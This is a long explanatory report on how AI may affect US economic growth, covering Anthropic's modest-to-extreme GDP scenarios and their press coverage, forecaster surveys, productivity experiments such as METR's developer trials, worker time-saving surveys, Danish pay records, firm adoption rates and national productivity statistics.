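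Growth in the capital stock raises this 13.4% to a GDP gain of 32.4%. The gain would be only about 22% under Acemoglu's rule that capital grows in line with GDP. In this scenario, capital grows faster than GDP because servers and software replace workers, so firms want more capital for each dollar of output. This demand raises the return on capital after depreciation from 6.5% to 8.3% a year, which attracts more investment. By early 2030, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

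Faster research adds little. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so a GDP gain of 32% raises research spending by 32%. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The stock of ideas therefore grows by about 2.0% a year instead of 1.7%, and by 2030 it is only 0.6% larger than without AI. If research spending stayed 32% higher permanently, the stock would eventually settle about 10% higher, but that would take decades.

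In this model, better ideas do not lead to better AI, so any self-improvement by AI systems has to be included in the assumptions about how much work they can do and how well. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement.

### Who receives the extra output

| Compared with no AI, at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of knowledge workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
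| Wages of other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income from work | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Capital's share of income (40% without AI) | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about $20 trillion, the same as they would without AI. Nearly all of the additional $10.9 trillion goes to the owners of capital. Knowledge jobs fall by 21.5% from their mid-2026 level, and 17.9% of knowledge workers are unemployed, because an office worker cannot quickly become an electrician. Other workers' pay rises by a third because they do the work that AI cannot. For example, if AI speeds up building designs and permits, more projects can start and demand for builders rises.

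The fall in wages and the rise in unemployment depend on how quickly employers cut pay, which nobody can predict well. If wages adjusted immediately, knowledge workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, knowledge workers would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

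### The number in Bangkok

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the $44 trillion figure on 17 October 2026 at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. He said it "sounds very outlandish" but follows from AI continuing to improve, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). Reuters wrote that an internal model was "forecasting" that AI could expand the economy to this size, and did not mention the two milder scenarios.

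Other outlets went further. The headline of Hammoud (2026), *Anthropic sees AI lifting U.S. GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*, presented the scenario as the company's expectation. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that AI could "nearly double" output, which would mean a GDP of about $60 trillion. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, kept the qualification "under certain conditions" but credited AI with an increase of nearly 50%.

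That percentage includes growth that would happen anyway. GDP rises from about $30 trillion to $44.4 trillion, an increase of $14.4 trillion, or 48%. Without AI, it would still grow by $3.5 trillion, to $33.5 trillion. AI adds the other $10.9 trillion, which is 32.4% of that baseline and 24.5% of the enlarged economy. The extreme scenario comes close to Trump's 25%, if he meant that a quarter of GDP would exist only because of AI.

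The number is also very sensitive to timing, since about half of the $10.9 trillion comes in 2029. If the same events happened a year later, AI's gain at the start of 2030 would be about 16% instead of 32%, and GDP would be $38.8 trillion.

Clark's explanation of the $44.4 trillion figure does not fit the model well. He pointed to AI's effect on scientific discovery and said that such growth would require new industries and inventions. But nearly all of the gain in the model comes from automating work that people already do. Research contributes very little, and the extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

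Korinek and colleagues write that their three scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", and that none can yet be ruled out. Co-author Peter McCrory told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026)).

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the technology that produces these gains. When Clark spoke, the company was preparing to list its shares, and investors reportedly expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A scenario in which capital income rises by 81% suggests that the company's products could be very valuable. But a company that only wanted to promote its products would be unlikely to publish an estimate that they could put nearly one in five knowledge workers out of a job. Korinek and colleagues also publish their equations and the basis for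 each assumption, so other economists can check the result.

### The capital it would take

Investment is the hardest part of the extreme scenario to believe. Korinek and colleagues put the capital stock at about 3.5 times annual GDP, which would be $117 trillion at the start of 2030 without AI. A stock 56% larger would contain another $66 trillion of buildings, machines and software. Adding that much over three and a half years would require about $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment. US private investment, including housing, now totals about $6 trillion a year.

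The result depends on the assumption that capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rent it earns. Korinek and colleagues admit that this requires more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but argue that companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it in a year or two. If capital grew by only 1% for every 1% rise in rent, AI's gain would be 21.3% and GDP would be $40.7 trillion. Even that would take about $39 trillion of additional capital.

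Falling prices could make these sums more manageable. The model has a single type of capital, so it does not distinguish a server from an office building, even though the price of computing power falls every year. If AI becomes so cheap that it can replace a worker with very little equipment, the economy could get most of the gain for much less money. But power stations and chip factories do not get cheaper nearly as fast.

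### Very fast growth and its bottlenecks

Some economists think that growth could exceed 15%. Korinek argues in slides on the Bank of England's website that labour has been the bottleneck of the industrial age. A company can build a second factory but not the people to work in it, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI and robots could do the work of people, the economy could produce labour too, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit what additional machines add.

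Suppose machines can do every kind of work, and each produces goods worth its own price every year. Each year, their owners reinvest a fifth of the output, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year (20% minus 5%), and so does output, for as long as materials and energy last. Today, a dollar of American capital helps to produce only about 29 cents of GDP a year, even with people operating it. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a fully used rack of AI servers pays for itself in about a year, which is closer to the example, but servers cannot yet mine copper or build other servers.

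If the machines also improve themselves, growth accelerates, because more output funds more research, which leads to better machines and still more output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of such explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

The main argument against this is that the tasks that improve least hold back the total. Charles Jones, one of the model's authors, has long studied this problem. With an elasticity of substitution of σ between tasks, and AI doing a share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, instantly and for free, the most that productivity can reach is

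productivity ÷ today's productivity = 1 ÷ (1 − s)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work that people used to do. Labour's share is 60%, so that work makes up 18% of all costs. If AI did it for nothing, productivity would be at most 1 ÷ 0.82², or 1.49 times today's level. If AI did all knowledge work for nothing, the limit would be about 2.6 times, or 1.9 times with an elasticity of 0.25. Korinek and colleagues report that Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume an elasticity below 0.5.

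Even with bottlenecks this strong, the economy could reach $44.4 trillion, which requires a productivity gain of only 13%. But the bottlenecks would prevent growth of 15% a year from lasting for decades unless machines also learned to do physical work. The dispute over fast growth is therefore largely about robots, which the model excludes.

Research has its own bottlenecks, because people have to grow cells and test batteries. Clark responds that AI systems can increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely, which could automate experiments (EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026)). Some of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment.

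### What economists and other groups expect

Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely their scenarios are, but Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth. The Forecasting Research Institute ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants gave low, middle and high forecasts of average annual GDP growth for the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They answered first according to their overall beliefs, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI.

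In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it can perform the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. According to the participants' instructions, the cases described what AI could do, and regulation or social norms might delay its use.

| Group | Participants | Growth to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
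|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The figures are medians, and not everybody answered the growth questions.

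Over the same five years, GDP grows by an average of about 2.3% a year in Anthropic's modest scenario, 3.6% in the substantial one and 7.9% in the extreme one. The economists' main forecast is slightly above the modest scenario, and their forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the substantial one. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges, growth above 6.4% had a 10% chance even with rapid progress. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. If growth as fast as in the extreme scenario could happen only with rapid progress, multiplying the two chances gives it a probability of little more than 1%.

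These economists imagined more capable AI than Anthropic did, since their rapid case includes robots, but still expected much less growth. Their forecast for growth up to 2030 could be low because AI would reach those abilities only that year, but they also expected only 3.5% growth two decades later. In their written answers, they mentioned shortages of chips and power, an ageing population, trade wars and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. The most optimistic fifth of all participants expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles.

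The sample has weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the participants as "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers adjusted for experience and location, but not for whatever made these participants willing to spend that long on AI forecasts. AI has also improved since February.

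Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not settle the argument about bottlenecks by itself.

Anthropic also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues put the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question into their model, which gave a median GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030 and growth of 5.3% in the final year. Michigan Public reported in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that the average respondent projected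 a significant boost to economic growth, but the survey did not ask about growth. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about growth directly, their median answer was 2.4% a year.

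## Productivity gains measured among workers and firms

Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 AI will cut the cost of the work it does by 55%. Economists have measured the savings so far with experiments, surveys and pay records. People often finish single tasks much faster with AI, but American workers as a whole say it saves them about 2% of their working time. Nine out of ten executives surveyed in four countries saw no effect yet on their firm's productivity.

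### Experiments on single tasks

The customer-service experiment that Acemoglu used was one of the earliest in a real workplace. A software company gradually gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, so the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Across about 5,000 agents, those with the assistant resolved roughly 14% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little. The assistant was older than ChatGPT, so the 14% is a poor estimate of the gains from AI in 2026.

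Most office work is more varied than customer support. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with about 6,000 office workers and gave half of them an AI tool. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), those who used it spent 25% less time on email and seemed to finish documents moderately faster, but spent about as much time in meetings as before. Shortening a meeting, unlike answering email faster, requires everyone in it to agree. Averaged across everyone offered the tool, including those who didn't use it, the time saved on email was 1.4 hours a week.

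The best-known negative result comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed that AI had reduced the time they took by 20% (Dubach, 2026).

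METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that carry out many steps by themselves. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. The *Joules-to-GDP* experiments of 2026 found a similar saving of 23% for experts, with similar uncertainty.

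METR thinks its new figures are probably too low, because developers kept out of the trial the tasks that AI helps with most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take five hours without AI and 4% less time with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total from 65 hours to about 45, a saving of about 30%. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

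METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off, and participants who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown measured then is therefore out of date.

### Hours that workers say they save

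Surveys cover many more people and kinds of work than experiments do, but they depend on workers' own estimates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) draws on a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. People who used generative AI for their job in the previous week were asked how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The reported savings equaled 2.17% of all hours worked in the second quarter of 2026, including the hours of people who do not use AI, up from 1.41% at the end of 2024.

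FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* also reports, from the same survey, that 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and that people used it during 6.3% of all work hours. If users work 40 hours a week, the average user spends 6.4 hours with AI and saves 2.2 hours. They therefore do 8.6 hours' worth of work in 6.4 hours, a saving of 26%, close to the 27% that Acemoglu took from experiments. The national total is small mainly because people use AI for a small share of their work hours.

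A government survey gives a similar picture. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of American workers had used AI on the job by March 2026, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. That makes 38.5% of all workers. The answers about time saved varied widely:

| Time saved in the past week | Share of that week's users |
|---|---|
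| More than 4 hours | 15% |
| 3 to 4 hours | 15% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 31% |
| Less than 1 hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI took extra time | 3% |

The average saving is about two hours if the top bracket is counted as six hours saved, the bottom as one hour lost, and the others at their midpoints. It rises to 2.6 hours if people in the top bracket save ten. The average therefore depends heavily on a small group whose savings the question does not measure precisely, and Bick and colleagues' top bracket also starts at four hours.

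Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Only 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If they actually saved half as much time as they reported, the national total falls by more than a quarter.

Scientists are among the heaviest users. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day. They put most of the saved time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, and it had no comparison group of scientists without AI.

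All these answers depend on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. METR's developers overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points, and the same error would turn the 26% saving in Bick and colleagues' survey into a 13% loss. That correction is probably too large for most workers, since METR's developers were experts working on code they knew well, and the experiments in customer support and writing found real gains. Measured times can also mislead because they miss changes in the work itself. Some of METR's developers said that AI changed the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.

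### From hours saved to output

Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more. The calculation has three factors:

extra work = share of workers using AI × share of their hours saved × part of that time turned into more work

Bick and colleagues' survey supplies the first two. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used AI, and they saved 5.5% of their hours (2.2 out of 40). If they turned 60% of the saved time into more work, the result is

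39.2% × 5.5% × 60% ≈ 1.3%

The 60% is the least certain of the three numbers. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) survey of small-business workers, six in ten AI users said they put the time they saved into more and better work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that 85% of Danish chatbot users moved saved time to other job tasks. Both figures are shares of people, not of hours, and the other tasks may be less valuable than the ones AI sped up.

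With Acemoglu's labour share of 57% and no new equipment, this raises output by 0.7%, or about $240 billion a year in a $32 trillion economy. The gain approaches 1.3% once firms have added equipment in proportion.

| Saved time turned into work | Extra work | Gain in output with existing equipment | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.4% | $120 billion |
| 60% | 1.3% | 0.7% | $240 billion |
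| 85% | 1.8% | 1.1% | $340 billion |
| 100% | 2.2% | 1.2% | $400 billion |

These gains over a baseline have built up over several years, so they add much less to annual growth. The time saved rose from 1.81% of all hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17% a year later. If 60% of that increase went into additional work, it added about 0.1 percentage points to growth, the same as the annual boost to total factor productivity that the Congressional Budget Office assumed in February.

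Productivity also depends on how workers use the rest of the time they save. If they go home early and their employer records shorter hours, output per hour rises even though output does not. If they stay at their desks and read the news, neither changes.

The calculation also leaves out work that AI does with no employee involved. When a company's chatbot answers a customer, for example, no worker can report having saved time. Surveys of workers will miss more of AI's effect as firms use more AI of this kind.

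### Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard use monthly official records of pay and hours rather than self-reports. They linked these records to survey answers that they and Statistics Denmark collected in late 2024 from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the pay of chatbot users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT appeared. Comparing pay levels alone would have been misleading because users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, according to the research summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who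 reported large time savings. Employment and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

Productivity may still have risen. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output because they had company accounts only up to 2022. Workers can also produce more without earning more if their employers or customers keep the gain. If Danish users saved about 5% of their hours, roughly as American users did, an effect on pay of less than 2% would mean that less than half of the benefit reached them. But the finding on hours makes it unlikely that people used much of the saved time to work shorter days, at least in occupations where the records capture actual hours.

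Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. They may have been ambitious people who would have moved anyway, and there were too few of them to affect the average. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common.

### How many firms use AI

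The share of American firms using AI is still rising. In the Census Bureau's business survey, it was 17.3% in November 2025. It was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a BEA working paper described by TechInformed, and 24.6% in the survey period that ended on 4 October, according to a chart of the official data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Older figures from this survey are not comparable with newer ones. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the reported share jumped from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. A chart that doesn't mark this change would falsely suggest a boom in adoption.

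Other surveys give very different rates because they count different things:

| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 24.6% |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | To Oct. 2026 | 40.7% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | Q2 2026 | 39.2% |
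| Employees who say their organisation has integrated AI | Q2 2026 | 47% |
| Firms whose executives report using any AI technology | Nov. 2025 | 78% |

Willison (2026) calculated the figure for large firms in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by averaging six surveys. Most firms are small, so the rate is lower when all firms count equally than when they are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives an unweighted rate of 18% and a weighted rate of 32% for the same period. The 47% comes from Gallup, as Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Executives give the highest rate partly because their survey lists technologies including image processing and robotics, which a business owner answering the Census Bureau might not think of as AI.

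None of these rates measures how much a firm uses AI. A company that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its whole accounts department. Adoption can therefore rise quickly without much effect on output, or level off while output rises.

### What executives report

The 78% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey also covered results, and defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee.

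| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average effect over the past three years | 0.2–0.3% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Expected effect over the next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The executives expect a productivity gain over the next three years almost five times as large as the one they saw in the last three. For the United States, 2.3% over three years is about 0.75 percentage points a year, well within the range of economists' task-based estimates. The 1.4% average consists of 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer employees, so the executives expect a little over half of the productivity gain to appear as extra output, close to the 60% in the example above.

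The averages are approximate because executives chose from five categories. Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain below 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. The 12% of firms that expect a gain of more than 5% account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average. If those firms gain 15% on average, the overall figure would be 2.3%.

Executives' expectations deserve some weight, because Yotzov and colleagues show that the same panels' forecasts of their sales and employment a year ahead have been accurate. Firms have also become better at predicting whether they will use AI. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. But next year's sales and a firm's own use of AI are easier to predict than the effects of a new technology over three years.

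A smaller survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, found clearer benefits. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reports gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and high-skill services. The gains came mostly from higher revenue for the same labour and capital, not from additional equipment. A firm can also raise its revenue by taking customers from a competitor, in which case its gain overstates the gain to the economy.

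### Why gains shrink on the way from task to firm

Workers say AI saves them 26% of their time on the tasks they use it for and about 2% of their total hours. The survey figures show that most of this difference is due to how rarely people use AI. Executives report a 0.3% gain in sales per employee.

Part of the gap between the other two numbers comes from how executives answer surveys. An executive who suspects that AI has raised productivity by half a percent may well tick "no impact". Many also cannot see what their staff do with AI, and workers who finish a task early have little reason to tell them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where employers did nothing to promote them.

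Tasks that AI doesn't speed up also limit a firm's gains, just as they limit the home inspector's and cause the scientists' growing backlog of hypotheses. Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of software development, and the rest is steps such as design, testing and review. If AI doubled the speed of coding and changed nothing else, a project would take 12.5–17.5% less time, and a team could complete 14–21% more projects.

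AI also creates work. In Denmark, 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. About 35% of the new tasks involved reviewing AI's output or checking that it followed the rules. These include teachers checking whether students used AI to write their homework, which takes time but doesn't improve education compared with the years before chatbots. In the U.S. Census Bureau survey, 13% of people who had used AI in the past week said that it had saved them no time or had made their work take longer.

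Another 26% of the new Danish tasks involved fitting AI into the firm, such as writing rules for its use or adapting it to existing procedures. Employers pay for this work, and for training, before they see much return. The benefits may also be concentrated in firms that make the effort. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own versions and offered training, 93% of workers had used them and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. But the training may not have caused the savings, because firms where chatbots are most useful are also the most likely to pay for training.

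Experience with earlier kinds of AI suggests that the costs can outweigh the benefits at first. Goldschlag cites a study of American manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who found that labour productivity fell in the short term after firms adopted AI and grew later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Some of the executives who now report no gain may be at the bottom of this curve. But the initial loss may be smaller this time, and the gain may come sooner, because an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a factory has to install sensors and rearrange its machines.

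## What national productivity statistics show

Surveys of workers suggest that AI added about 0.1 percentage points to US growth in the year to mid-2026. National productivity growth has risen by several times that amount. Output per hour rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The norm since the early 2000s has been 1–1.5% a year. Economists disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

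### Growth of about 2% a year

The figures cover nonfarm businesses, so they leave out government as well as farms. Marketplace (2025) gives the norm since the early 2000s and a figure for 2024 that BLS has since revised.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Two decades before 1995 | About 1.5% |
| Decade after 1995 | About 3% |
| Early 2000s to early 2020s | 1–1.5% |
| 2024 | 2.7% |
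| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has not accelerated as AI has spread. It was 2.5% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 and slightly lower in the latest year.

Productivity growth looks much stronger in the latest quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, although the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). BLS published that estimate on 5 November, before BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the figure for hours worked doesn't change, the revision would raise productivity growth over the year to 2.3% or 2.4%.

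### Why a few quarters cannot identify a cause

Quarterly productivity growth varies widely. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025. For the fourth quarter, BLS published two figures, 2.8% and 1.8%, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Hours fell by 0.2% in both versions, so the whole difference came from the estimate of output.

Estimates of hours worked are also revised. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered them for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Mainly for this reason, its estimate of average productivity growth since the end of 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That revision is twice the annual contribution from AI that the worker surveys imply.

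A rough calculation shows how long one has to wait for a clear signal. Suppose quarterly growth typically strays 2.5 points from its long-run rate, and that an acceleration has to be twice the margin of error before anyone should believe it. Then

quarters needed = (2 × 2.5 ÷ acceleration)²

An acceleration of one percentage point takes 25 quarters, or about six years, to stand out. Half a point takes 25 years, and a tenth of a point takes more than 600. These figures overstate the wait, because a strong quarter often follows a weak one and the errors partly cancel out. But four or five good quarters are still weak evidence of a lasting change, and they don't show what caused it.

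Output per hour can rise for reasons other than AI, such as heavier use of existing equipment. Ernie Tedeschi, an economist quoted in Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026), finds that this explains the recent gains, and gives longer factory runs, busier servers and fuller hotels as examples. A hotel that fills 90 rooms instead of 70 with the same staff produces more per hour without any new technology. Tedeschi still thinks AI contributed to the gains.

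AI can even contribute to this effect by raising demand. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centre building and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If employment therefore rose by about 0.3%, output per worker also rose by about 0.3%. That gain would come from people spending more, and it could disappear if AI stock prices collapsed.

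Changes in the mix of workers also affect average productivity. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers produce $100 an hour each and 10 produce $50. If two of the ten leave, average output rises from $95 to almost $96, or about 1%, even though no worker produces more than before.

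CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* sets out in full Philip Luck's argument that firms have been shedding workers they kept during the pandemic. Luck finds that output growth barely changed while hours grew much more slowly. With labour's share of income at 0.6, a one-percentage-point fall in labour growth raises measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth by 0.6 points if output and capital grow as before. According to Luck, the slowdown in labour growth is large enough to explain the entire pickup in TFP growth.

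This accounting does not rule out AI as a cause, since a labour-saving technology would let firms produce the same output with fewer hours. Luck acknowledges this, but adds that capital growth also slowed, which is odd if firms were investing heavily in such a technology. The one explanation he allows is that statisticians may be badly mismeasuring intangible capital, such as software, know-how and new ways of organising work. Economists who expect large delayed gains from AI hold a similar view.

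### The Federal Reserve staff paper

In a review of the evidence published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI.

The timing is strong evidence that AI was not the main cause of the pickup in productivity growth. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, and *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, by Çakır Melek and Gallin, finds that productivity was already growing by an average of 2.6% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, more than twice the average of the decade before the pandemic. In 2023, only 4.4% of companies told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Even if these companies were of average size and all became 20% more productive, the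 result would have been a one-time rise of 0.9% in national productivity. The faster growth over those six quarters raised productivity about 2% above where the pre-pandemic average would have left it.

Çakır Melek and Gallin mention remote work as one rival explanation for that period. It spread in 2020, so it fits the timing better than generative AI does. They also report that some economists expected the growth to fade because they thought it was part of the normal business cycle.

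Carollo and colleagues also find that AI adoption is growing fast, but that most firms either do not use AI or do not use it very intensively. According to a Chinese report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), only about 10% of workers use AI at work every day. The report also says that firms use it mostly in a few functions, such as IT, marketing, human resources and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where the gains might last longest.

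Prices are another check, because a technology that makes production much cheaper should eventually lower them. So far, demand from data centres has raised prices instead. Consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and information processing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year in the previous three years. Carollo and colleagues find that such increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation, while any cost savings from higher productivity are not yet visible.

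The clearest effects on jobs are in occupations that account for a limited share of all jobs. In one study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, mainly because firms hired fewer young people.

Carollo and colleagues think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They compare it with earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions.

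They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the strong third quarter or the AI models released since. The newer data do not overturn their conclusion about the pickup, which began years earlier. Their finding that AI's effect is small could become outdated much sooner, because more capable AI agents might produce gains that chatbots did not.

### Economists who see the start of an AI gain

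Some economists read the same statistics more hopefully. Alex Imas had written that the gains seen in experiments were not yet appearing in national data. He changed his mind in March 2026, after the large upward revision to productivity, and now writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he sees signs of AI in the totals. The revision makes the pickup more credible, but BLS made it by counting fewer hours, and fewer hours also fit Luck's explanation.

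Furman is more cautious. He believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The best argument for an early effect is that workers adopted AI before their employers did. Earlier research from the St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, Fortune (2026) reports. Total productivity grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the growth over those two years, although Fortune calls its effect modest. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.25% a year, AI would account for most of the growth above that rate.

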